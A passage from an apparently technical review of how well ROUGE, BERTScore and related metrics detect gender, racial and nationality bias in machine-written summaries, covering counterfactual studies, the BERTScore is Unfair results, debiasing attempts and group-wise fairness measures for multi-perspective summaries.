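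The researchers first had GPT-3.5 rate the relevance of each summary's content from 1 to 5. Summaries by a BART model trained on the XSum news collection averaged 4.30 for men and 4.37 for women, so these scores did not show women faring worse. The researchers then read the summaries of the articles where the male and female versions were easiest to tell apart. In this BART model's output, they found "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, usually about appointments to powerful positions. "First man" occurred once and "first male" never. The fictional first female executive Melissa Levin also came from this model.

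A human reader found the harm by using a similarity score to decide where to look. This is probably the best use of overlap in any of these studies, and it required matched versions of each article. Comparing a single summary with its source would have revealed little, since "first female" adds only two words.

The method also works for race. When it used names associated with Black and white Americans, six of the seven models had inclusion scores of 0.04 or less. The seventh, the XSum version of BART, scored 0.17, favouring people with Black-associated names.

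Newer models do not necessarily do better on this test. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) reran it on eight models as part of a broader fairness comparison, combining inclusion and hallucination bias into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.30, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.43 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.64, while the small Llama 3.2 3B scored highest at 0.75. The scores are normalised, so they can be used to rank the models but don't show how often any of them misrepresented someone.

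### Nationalities invented from names

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country, but left the stated nationality unchanged. In one case, they replaced the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard with Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described a former athlete from France who had won French championships, but BART's summary included the fabricated detail that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

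The researchers counted a summary as wrong if it gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the nationality in the text. BART did this in 27.1% of cases with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. Pegasus copied more of its wording from the source and made the mistake less often, but Asian names again had the highest rate, at 4.6%.

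They traced the errors to associations the models had learned before summarization training. They gave each model a sentence such as "[Name] is a citizen of" and checked which country it predicted. BART predicted the correct country for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of names from the Americas. The countries it predicted most accurately from names were generally the ones it hallucinated most often in summaries, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

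Ladhak and colleagues computed ROUGE on ordinary XSum news articles, not on the altered biographies. Their scores can therefore show whether choosing a model by ROUGE would have avoided the problem, but not whether an invented nationality lowers the score of the summary that contains it. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on the same biographies in *AdvSumm*, again with ROUGE from XSum.

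| System | ROUGE | Invented nationality, all names | Asian names |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ladhak and colleagues (ROUGE-L)* | | | |
| BART, all weights trained | 36.38 | 12.87% | 27.10% |
| BART, small added module trained | 35.11 | 6.71% | 12.76% |
| BART, last layer trained | 32.63 | 4.55% | 11.58% |
| *Gupta and colleagues (ROUGE-1)* | | | |
| BART | 43.45 | 5.61% | 13.41% |
| BART, with paraphrased training texts | 41.91 | 3.96% | 8.69% |
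| BART, trained with AdvSumm | 40.02 | 1.76% | 4.42% |
| Flan-T5 | 39.99 | 0.76% | 2.39% |
| Flan-T5, trained with AdvSumm | 37.86 | 0.72% | 2.33% |

AdvSumm is a training method that disturbs a model's internal representation of the source text so that the model learns to rely less on fragile cues such as names. The two studies report different rates for ordinary BART, so the figures can be compared only within each study.

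In both halves of the table, the system with the higher ROUGE score invents more nationalities, so a developer who chose the top scorer would have chosen the worst system for this harm. Pegasus is an exception, with a higher ROUGE-L than BART (38.33 against 36.38) and far fewer of these errors. A higher ROUGE score therefore doesn't consistently indicate either more or fewer invented nationalities.

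The XSum references may explain part of the pattern. Steen and Markert point out that these human-written summaries contain claims that the articles don't support. A model that learns to add plausible background, such as a nationality guessed from a name, may match these references better. Methods that limit such additions would then lower ROUGE scores somewhat. They could also make the model slightly worse at summarizing, which is how Gupta and colleagues interpret the drop for AdvSumm.

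Both studies exposed the harm by searching for one specific error. The researchers had chosen the new names themselves, so they knew which nationality to look for. The same check would miss an invented religion or occupation.

### Care records for men and women

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made counterfactual pairs from assessments of 617 older people from a London local authority, pairing each assessment with a gender-swapped version. Social workers use such records to judge how urgently someone needs help. Four models (Gemma, Llama 3, BART and T5) summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

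Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in word use, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma wrote that a man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that an otherwise identical woman had "subsequent health complications". It described men as "unable" to do things 373 times and women 276 times. It used "complex", often in the phrase "complex medical history", 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women.

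Rickman found these patterns by counting individual words and words related to themes such as physical health. Gemma's summaries also scored as more positive about women on the two automatic sentiment measures he used. This was partly because the summaries played down women's health problems, which could lead to women receiving less care, so the higher scores don't show that the model treated women better. The sentiment measures were also unreliable in general. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with each other, and Rickman discarded a third measure because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

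He also checked whether the models invented illnesses for men or omitted them for women. A search for 54 medical terms across all four models found only 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million opportunities. The differences therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out or described vaguely.

Rickman did not compute ROUGE or BERTScore. He argues that a single similarity score for paired summaries may show that they differ, but won't reveal that only one mentions physical disability. Gemma's output illustrates the difficulty. It used the word "text" 5,042 times in summaries of women and 2,726 times in summaries of men, because it more often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes". Care records rarely contain such a phrase, so ROUGE precision against the original record might well have been lower for women. But an auditor might reasonably have dismissed this gap as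 a quirk of style, since it could have come largely from the opening phrase.

Counterfactual comparisons need a control for rewording, because models can react to almost any change in wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) re-examined a study of medical triage that had reported significant effects from changing a patient's gender. It found that these effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of paraphrases that altered a similar share of the text. Rickman used no such paraphrases, but Gemma's differences ran in a consistent direction across hundreds of pairs, which is harder to explain by a general sensitivity to wording. Steen and Markert's test for representation bias has a partial control, because summaries for the same gender also came from articles with different first names.

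Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, computed ROUGE on counterfactual texts. They wrote the age, gender and cultural background of different applicants into 70 requests, such as loan or visa applications, each with arguments for and against approval. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarized the requests in English and Dutch. Huijzer and Chen then masked the demographic words in the summaries and compared the summaries' ROUGE scores against the original, their sentiment, and how likely the model was to approve the request given only the summary.

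They found little evidence of bias in the summaries, apart from significant differences by age for GPT-3.5 in English. When the same models judged the full requests directly, both were significantly biased, for example in favour of women and younger applicants. Of the three measures, the approval test is the most relevant to harm, because it shows whether describing an applicant differently would change the decision about them. A difference in ROUGE would show only that the models had kept more of the original wording for some applicants than for others.

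## Does BERTScore favour stereotypes itself?

ROUGE and BERTScore often give a harmful summary about the same score as a harmless one, which leaves a developer with no warning of the harm. A metric can also be biased, giving the harmful version a higher score. This is worse, because it can lead the developer to choose the system that stereotypes people more.

ROUGE only counts matching words, so a stereotype can affect it only through the texts being compared. BERTScore also depends on vectors that a language model learned from ordinary writing, which contains many stereotypes.

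### Sentences that differ by one word

In *BERTScore is Unfair*, Sun, He and colleagues (2022) tested ten metrics for social bias. Five of them, including BERTScore, use language models, and the other five, including ROUGE, mostly count shared words or characters.

Each test item has a neutral reference and two candidates that differ only in the words that identify a group, so that one candidate fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. In one item, the reference is "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk". One candidate replaces the second "the clerk" with "she" and the other with "he".

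Nothing in the reference reveals the clerk's gender, so a fair metric should score the candidates equally. BERTScore gave 70.14 to the candidate with "she", which fits the stereotype of a female clerk, and 38.87 to the one with "he". In another item, where a chief tips a housekeeper because the chief is satisfied, the candidate with "he" scored 63.43 and the one with "she" scored 42.97.

These scores are on a scale that Sun and colleagues constructed. For each metric and each set of items, they converted a raw score *S* to

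*Ŝ* = 100 × (*S* − *S*<sub>min</sub>) / (*S*<sub>max</sub> − *S*<sub>min</sub>)

where *S*<sub>min</sub> and *S*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest scores that the metric gave in that set. They defined bias as the average gap between the two candidates, ignoring its direction:

Bias = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Ŝ*<sub>*i*,1</sub> − *Ŝ*<sub>*i*,2</sub>|

The carpenter item contributes a gap of 31.27 points. The gender items come from WinoBias, a collection of sentences for testing whether software links pronouns to the right person. Items for the other five attributes come from CrowS-Pairs, a crowdsourced collection of stereotypes. To make neutral references for these, the researchers removed or replaced the identifying words, so that "old people put on weight" became "people put on weight". The results for BERTScore and ROUGE-1 were:

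| Attribute | Pairs | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 396 | 6.99 | 0.21 |
| Race | 179 | 2.59 | 0.12 |
| Socioeconomic status | 130 | 7.40 | 3.40 |
| Religion | 105 | 4.63 | 1.02 |
| Age | 71 | 8.23 | 3.83 |
| Physical appearance | 62 | 7.94 | 2.01 |

BERTScore had the larger gap on every attribute. The four gender items printed as examples have an average gap of 24 points, much larger than the typical item's.

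Of the ten metrics, those built on language models had gender gaps of about 7 to 21 points, while the others had gaps under 1.3. BERTScore had the smallest gap in the first group, and BLEURT, a language model trained to predict human ratings, had the largest (20.93). The difference between the two groups was less clear for other attributes. On race, for example, METEOR, a word-matching metric that accepts synonyms, had a slightly larger gap than BERTScore (2.79 against 2.59).

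BERTScore's gender gap varies considerably with the language model it runs on. The 6.99 in the table is for RoBERTa-large, the default. The gap was 3.75 with RoBERTa-base, 4.39 with BERT-large, 8.36 with DistilBERT and 8.73 with BERT-base. Sun and colleagues' experiments on reducing bias start from BERT-large and BERT-base, so their starting figures differ from the main result.

### How a pronoun changes the score

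The carpenter reference contains no pronoun, so BERTScore matches "she" or "he" with some other word. If the vector for "she" is closer to "clerk" than the vector for "he" is, the stereotyped candidate gets a better match and a higher score.

Sun and colleagues illustrated this with MoverScore, another metric that matches words by their vectors. In a sentence about a nurse, "she" matched "nurse" but "he" matched "the". They did not publish the same illustration for BERTScore, but it matches words in a similar enough way for the explanation to be plausible.

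A second effect probably contributes to the lower score. Because the vectors are contextual, a pronoun's vector can reflect which person the model links it to. If a stereotype leads the model to link "he" to the carpenter instead of the clerk who needed a desk, the pronoun and nearby words such as "needed" may match less well.

### Sensitivity to gender or preference for stereotypes?

The bias formula ignores direction, so a large value does not by itself show that a metric favours stereotypes. For example, a metric that scored "she" ten raw points above "he", whatever the job, would have a large bias by this formula, but on a balanced set of items it would favour the stereotype only half the time.

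Sun and colleagues chose the formula deliberately. They argue that if a metric favours the stereotype in half the items and the opposite in the other half, each of those candidates has still received an unfair score. That is a good reason to call the metric unfair, but we need a signed average to tell whether it rewards stereotypes. Sun and colleagues published one for gender in an appendix.

The two averages together show how much of the gap runs in each direction. Let *a* be the average advantage of stereotyped candidates and *b* the average advantage of the others, each taken over all the items. For BERTScore, *a* + *b* = 6.99 and *a* − *b* = 4.43, so *a* = 5.71 and *b* = 1.28. About 82% of the total gap therefore favours the stereotype. The same calculation for the other metrics gives:

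| Metric | Average gap | Signed average | Share favouring the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 6.99 | 4.43 | 82% |
| BARTScore | 9.47 | 3.54 | 69% |
| BLEURT | 27.08 | 7.92 | 65% |
| PRISM | 7.13 | 1.31 | 59% |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 1.67 | 56% |

(PRISM scores a text by how probable a paraphrasing model finds it. BLEURT's gap is larger here than in the main results because this comparison used a different version.)

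BERTScore has the smallest gap of the five metrics but the most consistent lean. The criticism therefore still holds for gender, and the consistency of the lean strengthens it. For the other five attributes, no figure shows the direction of the lean, and ordinary differences in meaning may explain some of the gaps. For instance, one reference replaces "apartment" with "house" to remove a hint of social class. A metric has good reason to score different kinds of home differently when the reference says "house".

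The rescaling makes the size of the gaps hard to interpret. Suppose the raw BERTScores for the gender items ran from 0.94 to 0.99. The 31-point gap in the carpenter item would be 0.016 on the raw scale, and the average gap of 7 points would be 0.0035. One unusually low score would stretch the range and shrink every gap in the set. Comparisons between metrics, or between language models inside BERTScore, therefore depend partly on how widely each one's scores spread. The contrast with ROUGE is more reliable because two equal scores stay equal under any rescaling.

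The items are also single sentences, so one pronoun affects the score more than it would in a longer text. If a gap of 0.0035 came from one word in a 13-word candidate, the same word in a 100-word summary would change the score by about 0.0005. A summary that repeats the stereotype several times would gain more, but such a small advantage would seldom decide which of two quite different systems scores higher.

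### Tests on captions and real summaries

In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) tested whether photograph captions score higher when they mention men rather than women. They selected captions that mentioned only males and had gender-neutral references, then swapped the gender words to make a female version of each.

| Metric | Male version higher, Flickr8k (340 pairs) | Male version higher, Composite (203 pairs) |
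|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 59% | 56% |
| BLEURT, highest score over references | 90% | 97% |
| A ROUGE variant | 0% (all tied) | 0% (all tied) |

BERTScore's averages for the male and female versions were identical to three decimal places, at 0.898 on Flickr8k and 0.927 on Composite. Chance could readily explain the 56%, but not the 59%. Gao and Wan did not run the reverse test on captions originally about women, so part of the preference may be for the original wording. For example, a caption written about a man with a beard could easily sound odd when reworded to describe a woman.

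This result doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because a metric that scores "she" higher for nurses and "he" higher for managers can still have equal averages for men and women. Gao and Wan adapted a test from psychology to measure stereotypes of that kind. For each word, such as "executive" or "home", they subtracted its average score against women's names from its average score against men's names. They then compared the differences for career words with those for family words.

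BERTScore showed a significant stereotype in only two of 12 such tests, which covered career, maths and science. It showed more of a pattern for race, with African American names or terms significantly further from pleasant words than European American ones in four of ten tests. Race had one of the smallest gaps in Sun and colleagues' results, but that doesn't rule out racial associations that names can trigger.

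In their last experiment, the closest to ordinary summarization, Gao and Wan swapped gender words in both the candidates and the references of two collections of news summaries, then checked whether each metric still agreed with human ratings of the summarizers. On one collection, BERTScore's correlation with ratings of content coverage rose from 0.257 to 0.264. On the other, its correlation with ratings of relevance fell from 0.494 to 0.465, but ROUGE-1's fell slightly more, from 0.753 to 0.718. ROUGE changed partly because the swap turns both "his" and "him" into "her". These results give no clear sign that BERTScore's gender associations affect which summarizers it ranks highly.

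BERTScore usually runs on models from 2018 or 2019, and newer models could have different associations. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) tested six more recent multilingual models that turn whole sentences into vectors. For four kinds of stereotype, she compared how similar a context was to stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations. Six of the 24 differences were significant, compared with about one expected by chance, and all six favoured the stereotype. These six differences were small, between 0.006 and 0.013 in cosine similarity.

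The preference depended on training. The E5-base model had no significant preference on professions (0.0018), but a version trained to imitate the original model's outputs did (0.0129). These tests did not use BERTScore's word matching, so they show only that stereotyped associations persist in some newer vectors. Yadav also warns against comparing raw similarities between model families, because typical similarity levels differ for reasons unrelated to bias.

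### Reducing the bias

Sun and colleagues tried two ways of making BERTScore fairer. The simpler was to replace BERT-large with Zari, a set of Google models with weaker gender associations. One version was given extra training with more dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model so that it relies less on any single cue. Another was trained on text in which gender words had been swapped.

The second method adds an adapter, a small trainable module, to each layer of the original model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Training aims to make the metric give equal scores to a sentence and its gender-swapped version when each is compared with a neutral reference. It also aims to reproduce the original metric's scores on ordinary sentence pairs, so that the metric remains useful for judging quality.

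The table shows the gender gap and the correlation with human ratings for machine translation and summarization. The summary ratings measure how much of the reference's content a summary includes.

| Model inside BERTScore | Gender gap | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 4.39 | 0.796 | 0.464 |
| Zari, more dropout | 2.98 | 0.797 | 0.440 |
| Zari, gender-swapped text | 2.09 | 0.794 | 0.470 |
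| BERT-large with adapters | 2.69 | 0.792 | 0.468 |
| BERT-base | 8.73 | 0.796 | 0.465 |
| BERT-base with adapters | 4.21 | 0.794 | 0.473 |

Both methods reduced the gap by between a third and a half, with little loss of agreement with human ratings. Some of the bias therefore doesn't contribute to the metric's accuracy. But even the best version had a gap ten times ROUGE's 0.21, and BERT-base with adapters had about the same gap as untreated BERT-large. RoBERTa-base had a smaller gap, 3.75, without any treatment. The researchers tried to reduce only gender bias, and they did not apply either method to RoBERTa-large, the default model.

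Training a metric to ignore the difference between "he" and "she" might also stop it from detecting when a summary gets someone's gender wrong. Training on ordinary pairs should preserve some of that ability, but *BERTScore is Unfair* reports no test of it. All its gender references are neutral, so a metric that could not distinguish "he" from "she" would get a perfect result.

### Telling a fair metric from a blind one

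ROUGE does well on Sun and colleagues' test for this reason. Both carpenter candidates share 12 of their 13 words with the reference, so both get a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.89, and the stereotype isn't rewarded. A candidate that says "because the carpenter needed a desk" gets 0.93, although it names the wrong person. ROUGE doesn't single out stereotypes either, so it would penalise an invented "first female executive" no more than an invented "first regional executive".

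*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds of test to distinguish metrics that are fair from those that are merely insensitive to gender. It studied 11 metrics that score a translation against its source without a reference. English words such as "academic" can require a masculine or feminine form in Italian. The two forms should score equally when the source leaves the gender open, but the correct form should score higher when the source specifies it.

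Most of the metrics scored masculine forms higher when the gender was unspecified. Mistral 7B, a language model prompted to give ratings, looked almost perfectly fair, scoring feminine forms 99.6% as high as masculine ones on average. But when the preceding sentence made the gender clear, it failed to score the correct form higher 88% of the time, mostly because it gave both forms the same score. CometKiwi 23 XXL, a metric trained for translation, made errors in only 7% of cases where the sentence itself made the gender clear.

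ROUGE can pass the second kind of test if the reference states the gender. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, collected 92,049 images of people with various professions, activities and objects. For each image, they compared a correct caption with one that changed "man" to "woman" or the reverse. ROUGE always scored the correct caption higher, which was almost guaranteed because the reference used the correct word and otherwise matched both captions equally.

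CLIPScore, which uses a neural network to compare a caption with the image, did worse. Its accuracy differed significantly between men and women for 55% of the professions, activities and objects. For example, it was better at recognising women with necklaces and men playing basketball. When Qiu and colleagues then trained a captioning model with CLIPScore as the reward, the model's gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8% on these images and from 1.4% to 1.6% on a standard caption collection, though the second increase was well within the margin of error. A small bias can therefore do more damage when developers train a system to maximise the score than when they use the score to choose between finished systems.

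Adding CLIPScore to CIDEr, a word-matching metric for captions, removed the measured bias and improved agreement with human ratings. Adding BERTScore to ROUGE would not fix the carpenter example, because ROUGE would add the same amount to both candidates and their order would still depend on BERTScore. Word matching helps only when the reference contains a word that differs between the candidates.

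A metric can be biased on individual items even if its average score barely changes when the bias of the texts does. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that changing the examples in a prompt substantially shifted the gender bias of captions by six models. CLIPScore's average, which was between 25 and 35, never changed by more than 0.67. This may be partly because CLIPScore favours men in some captions and women in others, and these biases cancel out in the average.

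### Rescoring a text with the gender changed

Newer translation metrics still favour masculine translations. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five metrics, including two versions of MetricX from 2024, on English sentences that didn't specify gender. In all six target languages, every metric scored feminine translations lower on average than masculine ones. The gap was largest for a CometKiwi model in French, which scored feminine translations 90% as high as masculine ones.

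FairQE addresses gender bias without changing the metric. For each translation, a language model finds the words that indicate gender and writes masculine, feminine or neutral alternatives. The metric then scores every version. If the source leaves the gender open, the difference between the highest and lowest scores measures the bias. If the source specifies the gender, the bias is the amount by which an incorrect version outscores a correct one.

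FairQE multiplies the total score gap between the gendered versions by five to get *B*. It then gives a weight of *B*/(1 + *B*) to a second score, from a language model told to reason about gender, and the remaining weight to the original metric's score. Suppose the source leaves the gender open and the metric gives 0.80 to the feminine version and 0.84 to the masculine one. Then *B* is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the second score gets a weight of one-sixth. If all the versions score the same, FairQE keeps the original score.

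With CometKiwi 22 as the underlying metric, FairQE raised the feminine-to-masculine ratio in Spanish from 0.983 to 0.995. It also raised accuracy in Hindi from 55% to 74% when the source specified the gender, so the metric became less biased without getting worse at recognising the correct gender. But the language model that supplies the second score can have its own biases.

The same rescoring could show whether a summary's BERTScore depends on a pronoun. It would be much harder to apply to Gemma's care summaries, which more often described men as having a "complex medical history". The stereotype in those summaries comes from which details the model included, so a simple word swap would not produce the fair version.

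## Can the same scores reveal unfairness if they are computed group by group?

Group-by-group scores can reveal under-representation of the people who wrote the source. If each part of the source is labeled with its author's group, a program can compare the summary with each group's text separately. A low score for one group then suggests that the summary neglects it. This differs from Subbiah and colleagues' work on life stories, which averaged scores by the group of the person described, because here one summary has to represent several groups.

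*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* provides the strongest case for this method, even though it argues that ROUGE and BERTScore cannot measure fairness. Its two objections are that both scores measure similarity to a reference summary and that the reference may itself be biased. The paper then builds fairness measures from word matching, BERTScore and BARTScore. These measures avoid both objections because they compare the summary with its source instead of a reference.

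### Turning similarity into shares

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the source by group. Each group's share of the source's words is *p<sub>x</sub>*(*k*), where *k* stands for the group.
2. Compare the summary with each group's text.
3. Convert the results into shares of the summary, *p<sub>y</sub>*(*k*), which add up to 1.
4. Compare these shares with the target, which is *p<sub>x</sub>* if the standard is proportional representation.

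Word matching handles steps 2 and 3 by counting. Each word in the summary counts for every group whose text contains it, much like computing ROUGE-1 precision once per group. Suppose a ten-word summary has six words that only group A used and four, such as "the" and "stops", that both groups used. A gets ten matches and B gets four, so their shares are 0.71 and 0.29. If B wrote 30% of the source, the summary looks almost proportional, although it contains no word that only B used. Matching longer word sequences would avoid many of these accidental matches. The researchers tried this, but in more than 80% of cases the summary then had no overlap with the source.

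BERTScore and BARTScore return a similarity score *s<sub>k</sub>* for each group's text. A formula called softmax turns these scores into shares:

*p<sub>y</sub>*(*k*) = exp(*s<sub>k</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Lower values magnify the differences between scores. The researchers used 0.1.

### Measuring the shortfall

Three measures summarise how far the shares miss the target:

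- **Binary Unfair Rate (BUR)**, familiar from the audit of human-written references, treats a summary as unfair if any group has *p<sub>y</sub>*(*k*) < *τ* × *p<sub>x</sub>*(*k*). The threshold *τ* is usually 0.8.
- **Unfair Error Rate (UER)** is the average shortfall, (1/*r*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max(0, *p<sub>x</sub>*(*k*) − *p<sub>y</sub>*(*k*)), where *r* is the number of groups. A group with more than its share counts as zero.
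- **Area under the curve (AUC)** averages the fair-or-unfair verdict over every threshold from 0 to 1. For one summary, it equals 1 minus the lowest ratio of *p<sub>y</sub>*(*k*) to *p<sub>x</sub>*(*k*), so it shows how the worst-off group fares.

Suppose two groups wrote 70% and 30% of the source and have 80% and 20% of the summary. The smaller group needs at least 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and has 0.20, so the summary is unfair. The error rate is (0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.05. The smaller group has two-thirds of its proportional share, so the area is 0.33. (A fourth measure, second-order fairness, shows how unevenly the shortfalls fall on different groups. Here it is also 0.05.)

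The researchers suggest a strict threshold for politics and a looser one for product reviews. They say a threshold of 0 would require only that every group appear in the summary, but under their formula it passes every summary, even one that omits a group, because no share can be less than zero.

Nine language models summarized texts from PerspectiveSumm, a benchmark built for the study from six existing collections. It has 7,786 sources: tweets about Claritin and the 2016 US election, Amazon and Yelp reviews, US Supreme Court arguments and public debates. The groups are defined by gender, party, star rating, sentiment or speaker. Averaged over the three matching methods, the share of GPT-4's summaries that were unfair was 39% for Yelp, 66% for Claritin, 75% for Amazon and 97% for the Supreme Court.

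As with the Amazon references, the Supreme Court figure looks worse than it should because of the number of groups (three to ten speakers per source). By word matching alone, 95% of GPT-4's Supreme Court summaries were unfair, but their AUC was only 0.25, which implies that the worst-off speaker had about 75% of a proportional share on average. Many of these summaries therefore only narrowly missed the 80% threshold.

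### Settings that change the verdict

The temperature alone can determine whether a summary is classed as fair. Suppose two groups each wrote half of the source, and the summary's BERTScores against their texts are 0.60 and 0.55. At a temperature of 0.1, the second group's share is 0.378, below the required 0.4, so the summary is classed as unfair. At a temperature of 1, the share is 0.488 and the summary is classed as fair. The classification changes at a temperature of about 0.12, very close to the one the researchers chose.

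Raising the temperature can make the test harder to pass. If one group wrote 80% of the source, it needs at least 64% of the summary. At a temperature of 1, its BERTScore would have to be 0.58 higher than the other group's, which is hardly possible in practice, so nearly every summary would fail as unfair to the majority. At a temperature of 0.1, a lead of 0.058 is enough.

Word matching similarly shifts the measured shares towards equality, because words that both groups use count equally for both. The researchers found that GPT-3.5's Claritin summaries became less fair when the tweets were not split evenly between men and women. Some of that decline could come from how they measured fairness.

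The choice of matching method matters just as much. In the comparison with human references, the unfair rate for GPT-3.5's Yelp summaries ranged from 21% with word matching to 64% with BARTScore. The methods also disagree about which model is fairest. These are the unfair rates for three of the eight models tested on the election tweets, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | Word matching | BERTScore | BARTScore |
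|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57% (1st) | 84% (7th) | 94% (4th) |
| GPT-4 | 66% (3rd) | 79% (1st) | 95% (joint 6th) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% (5th) | 80% (2nd) | 91% (1st) |

The researchers mainly report the average of the three methods, as did Huang and colleagues in their study of pruning. Averaging hides disagreements between the methods and can also hide a mistake. Llama 2 70B has the lowest average error rate on Yelp, 2.81%, but only because its BERTScore figure is 0.03%, compared with 2.81% and 3.09% for the two smaller Llama 2 models. An average shortfall of 0.03% is impossible, since BERTScore classed 30% of the model's summaries as unfair. The true figure is probably about 3%, which would put Llama 2 70B behind both smaller models and GPT-4.

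### Agreement with human labels

The method detects extreme skew. For 100 Claritin sources, the researchers replaced the summary either with five tweets by men or with five tweets that matched the source's gender balance. All three matching methods rated the all-male sets as much less fair. This is a clear improvement on the reference-based ROUGE scores in *Fairness for Whom?*. Word matching penalized the all-male sets least, because women had used many of the same words.

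Because copied tweets are easy to trace, the researchers also tested summaries written in a model's own words. Four annotators labeled examples from 20 Claritin sources, 20 Yelp sources and 10 debates. They divided each summary into single facts, marked which group's text supported each fact, and calculated each group's share. On GPT-3.5's Claritin summaries, the shares computed with BARTScore correlated with the annotators' shares at 0.91.

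The agreement is close, but the figure covers one model, one topic, two groups and about 20 sources, and it applies only to BARTScore. The researchers also chose the temperature of 0.1 because its results agreed well with the human labels, so they used the same labels to adjust the method and to test it.

The human labels also depended on the procedure. After counting facts, the annotators rated how well each summary represented each group on a five-point scale, where anything below 5 meant unfair. For text-davinci-003, an older GPT-3.5 model, 15% of the Yelp summaries were unfair by fact counting and 65% by the ratings. For GPT-4, the figures were 40% and 88%. Such large differences between human labels make the automatic methods' disagreements less surprising, but they also leave no settled answer to calibrate those methods against.

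### Political summaries with known omissions

A better test of the scores needs summaries whose faults are known in advance. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) built 370 of them in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. The task was to summarize one political side's view of a topic from several opinion pieces by that side. Five annotators highlighted the passages that carried the main arguments in 50 sets of opinion pieces, and a language model rewrote each passage as a short key point.

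Ri and colleagues then combined the key points into summaries of varying quality. They left some points out and added false ones, either by taking a point from the opposing side or by reversing a real one. For example, a left-leaning article said that Florida governor Ron DeSantis's election police proposal threatened democracy, but a poor summary said the article praised the proposal for strengthening democracy.

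The key points in each source and summary were known, so the correct scores could be calculated. Coverage is the share of the source's key points that the summary includes. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's key points that match the source. If a source has four key points and a summary contains two of them plus one reversed point, the summary's coverage is 2/4 = 0.5 and its faithfulness is 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

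The next table shows how well each metric's scores correlated with the correct ones and how often the metric picked the better of two summaries of the same source. AlignScore is a model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

| Metric | Correlation | Better summary picked |
|---|---|---|
| *Coverage* | | |
| BERTScore recall | 0.53 | 81.5% |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.47 | 78.0% |
| LLM judge | 0.71 | 73.9% |
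| *Faithfulness* | | |
| AlignScore | 0.65 | 77.3% |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.33 | 71.4% |
| BERTScore precision | 0.37 | 65.5% |
| LLM judge | 0.71 | 53.7% |

Ri and colleagues' conclusion that traditional metrics underperform is right for faithfulness, where AlignScore beat both ROUGE and BERTScore on both tests. For coverage, it is right only about correlation. BERTScore recall and ROUGE both did better than the LLM judge at picking the summary that left out less, though ROUGE's lead was within the margin of error. Ri and colleagues tried seven language models as coverage judges, and the best picked correctly 77.1% of the time. All seven were open models from 2023 and 2024, so newer judges may do better.

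BERTScore can choose well between two summaries of the same source and still correlate less strongly across summaries of different sources, because a metric's typical score can vary from one source to another. BERTScore recall is therefore better suited to ranking two summaries of one source than to flagging a single summary as incomplete.

The scoring rules may also have put the LLM judge at a disadvantage. It gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so many pairs must have tied, and ties seem to have counted as failures. When Llama 3.3 70B judged faithfulness, its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the correct scores, but it picked the better summary only 34% of the time. With that correlation, it could hardly have done worse than chance unless ties counted against it.

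Several features of the test favour BERTScore. A summary with more key points is usually longer, and recall tends to rise with length, so BERTScore may succeed partly by detecting length. Ri and colleagues also ran BERTScore on a model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another, which may produce better vectors than the default model.

They also tested ROUGE as a way to choose the best of nine summaries that a Llama model wrote for each source. Using ROUGE gave worse results than using LLM judges. But this version of ROUGE averaged precision and recall, and another LLM judge with the same instructions helped grade the results. They didn't try BERTScore recall, which had done best at picking summaries with good coverage.

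These results support using similarity scores to check whether a summary leaves out parts of one group's case. They don't show that the scores can fairly measure how much of a summary reflects each of two groups. That requires comparing the summary with two different texts, and one group's text might score higher for reasons unrelated to coverage, such as a more standard dialect. The faithfulness results also show that a group can get credit for a summary that reverses its complaint, as candidate B did in the bus-route example, because most of the complaint's words still match that group's text.

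### Groups that repeat themselves

Each group's share of a summary may be the wrong measure of fairness, even when it is measured perfectly. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that research on fairness in opinion summaries has begun to look at which opinions a summary covers as well as which groups it represents. The reason, according to *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, is that proportional representation ignores repetition in the source.

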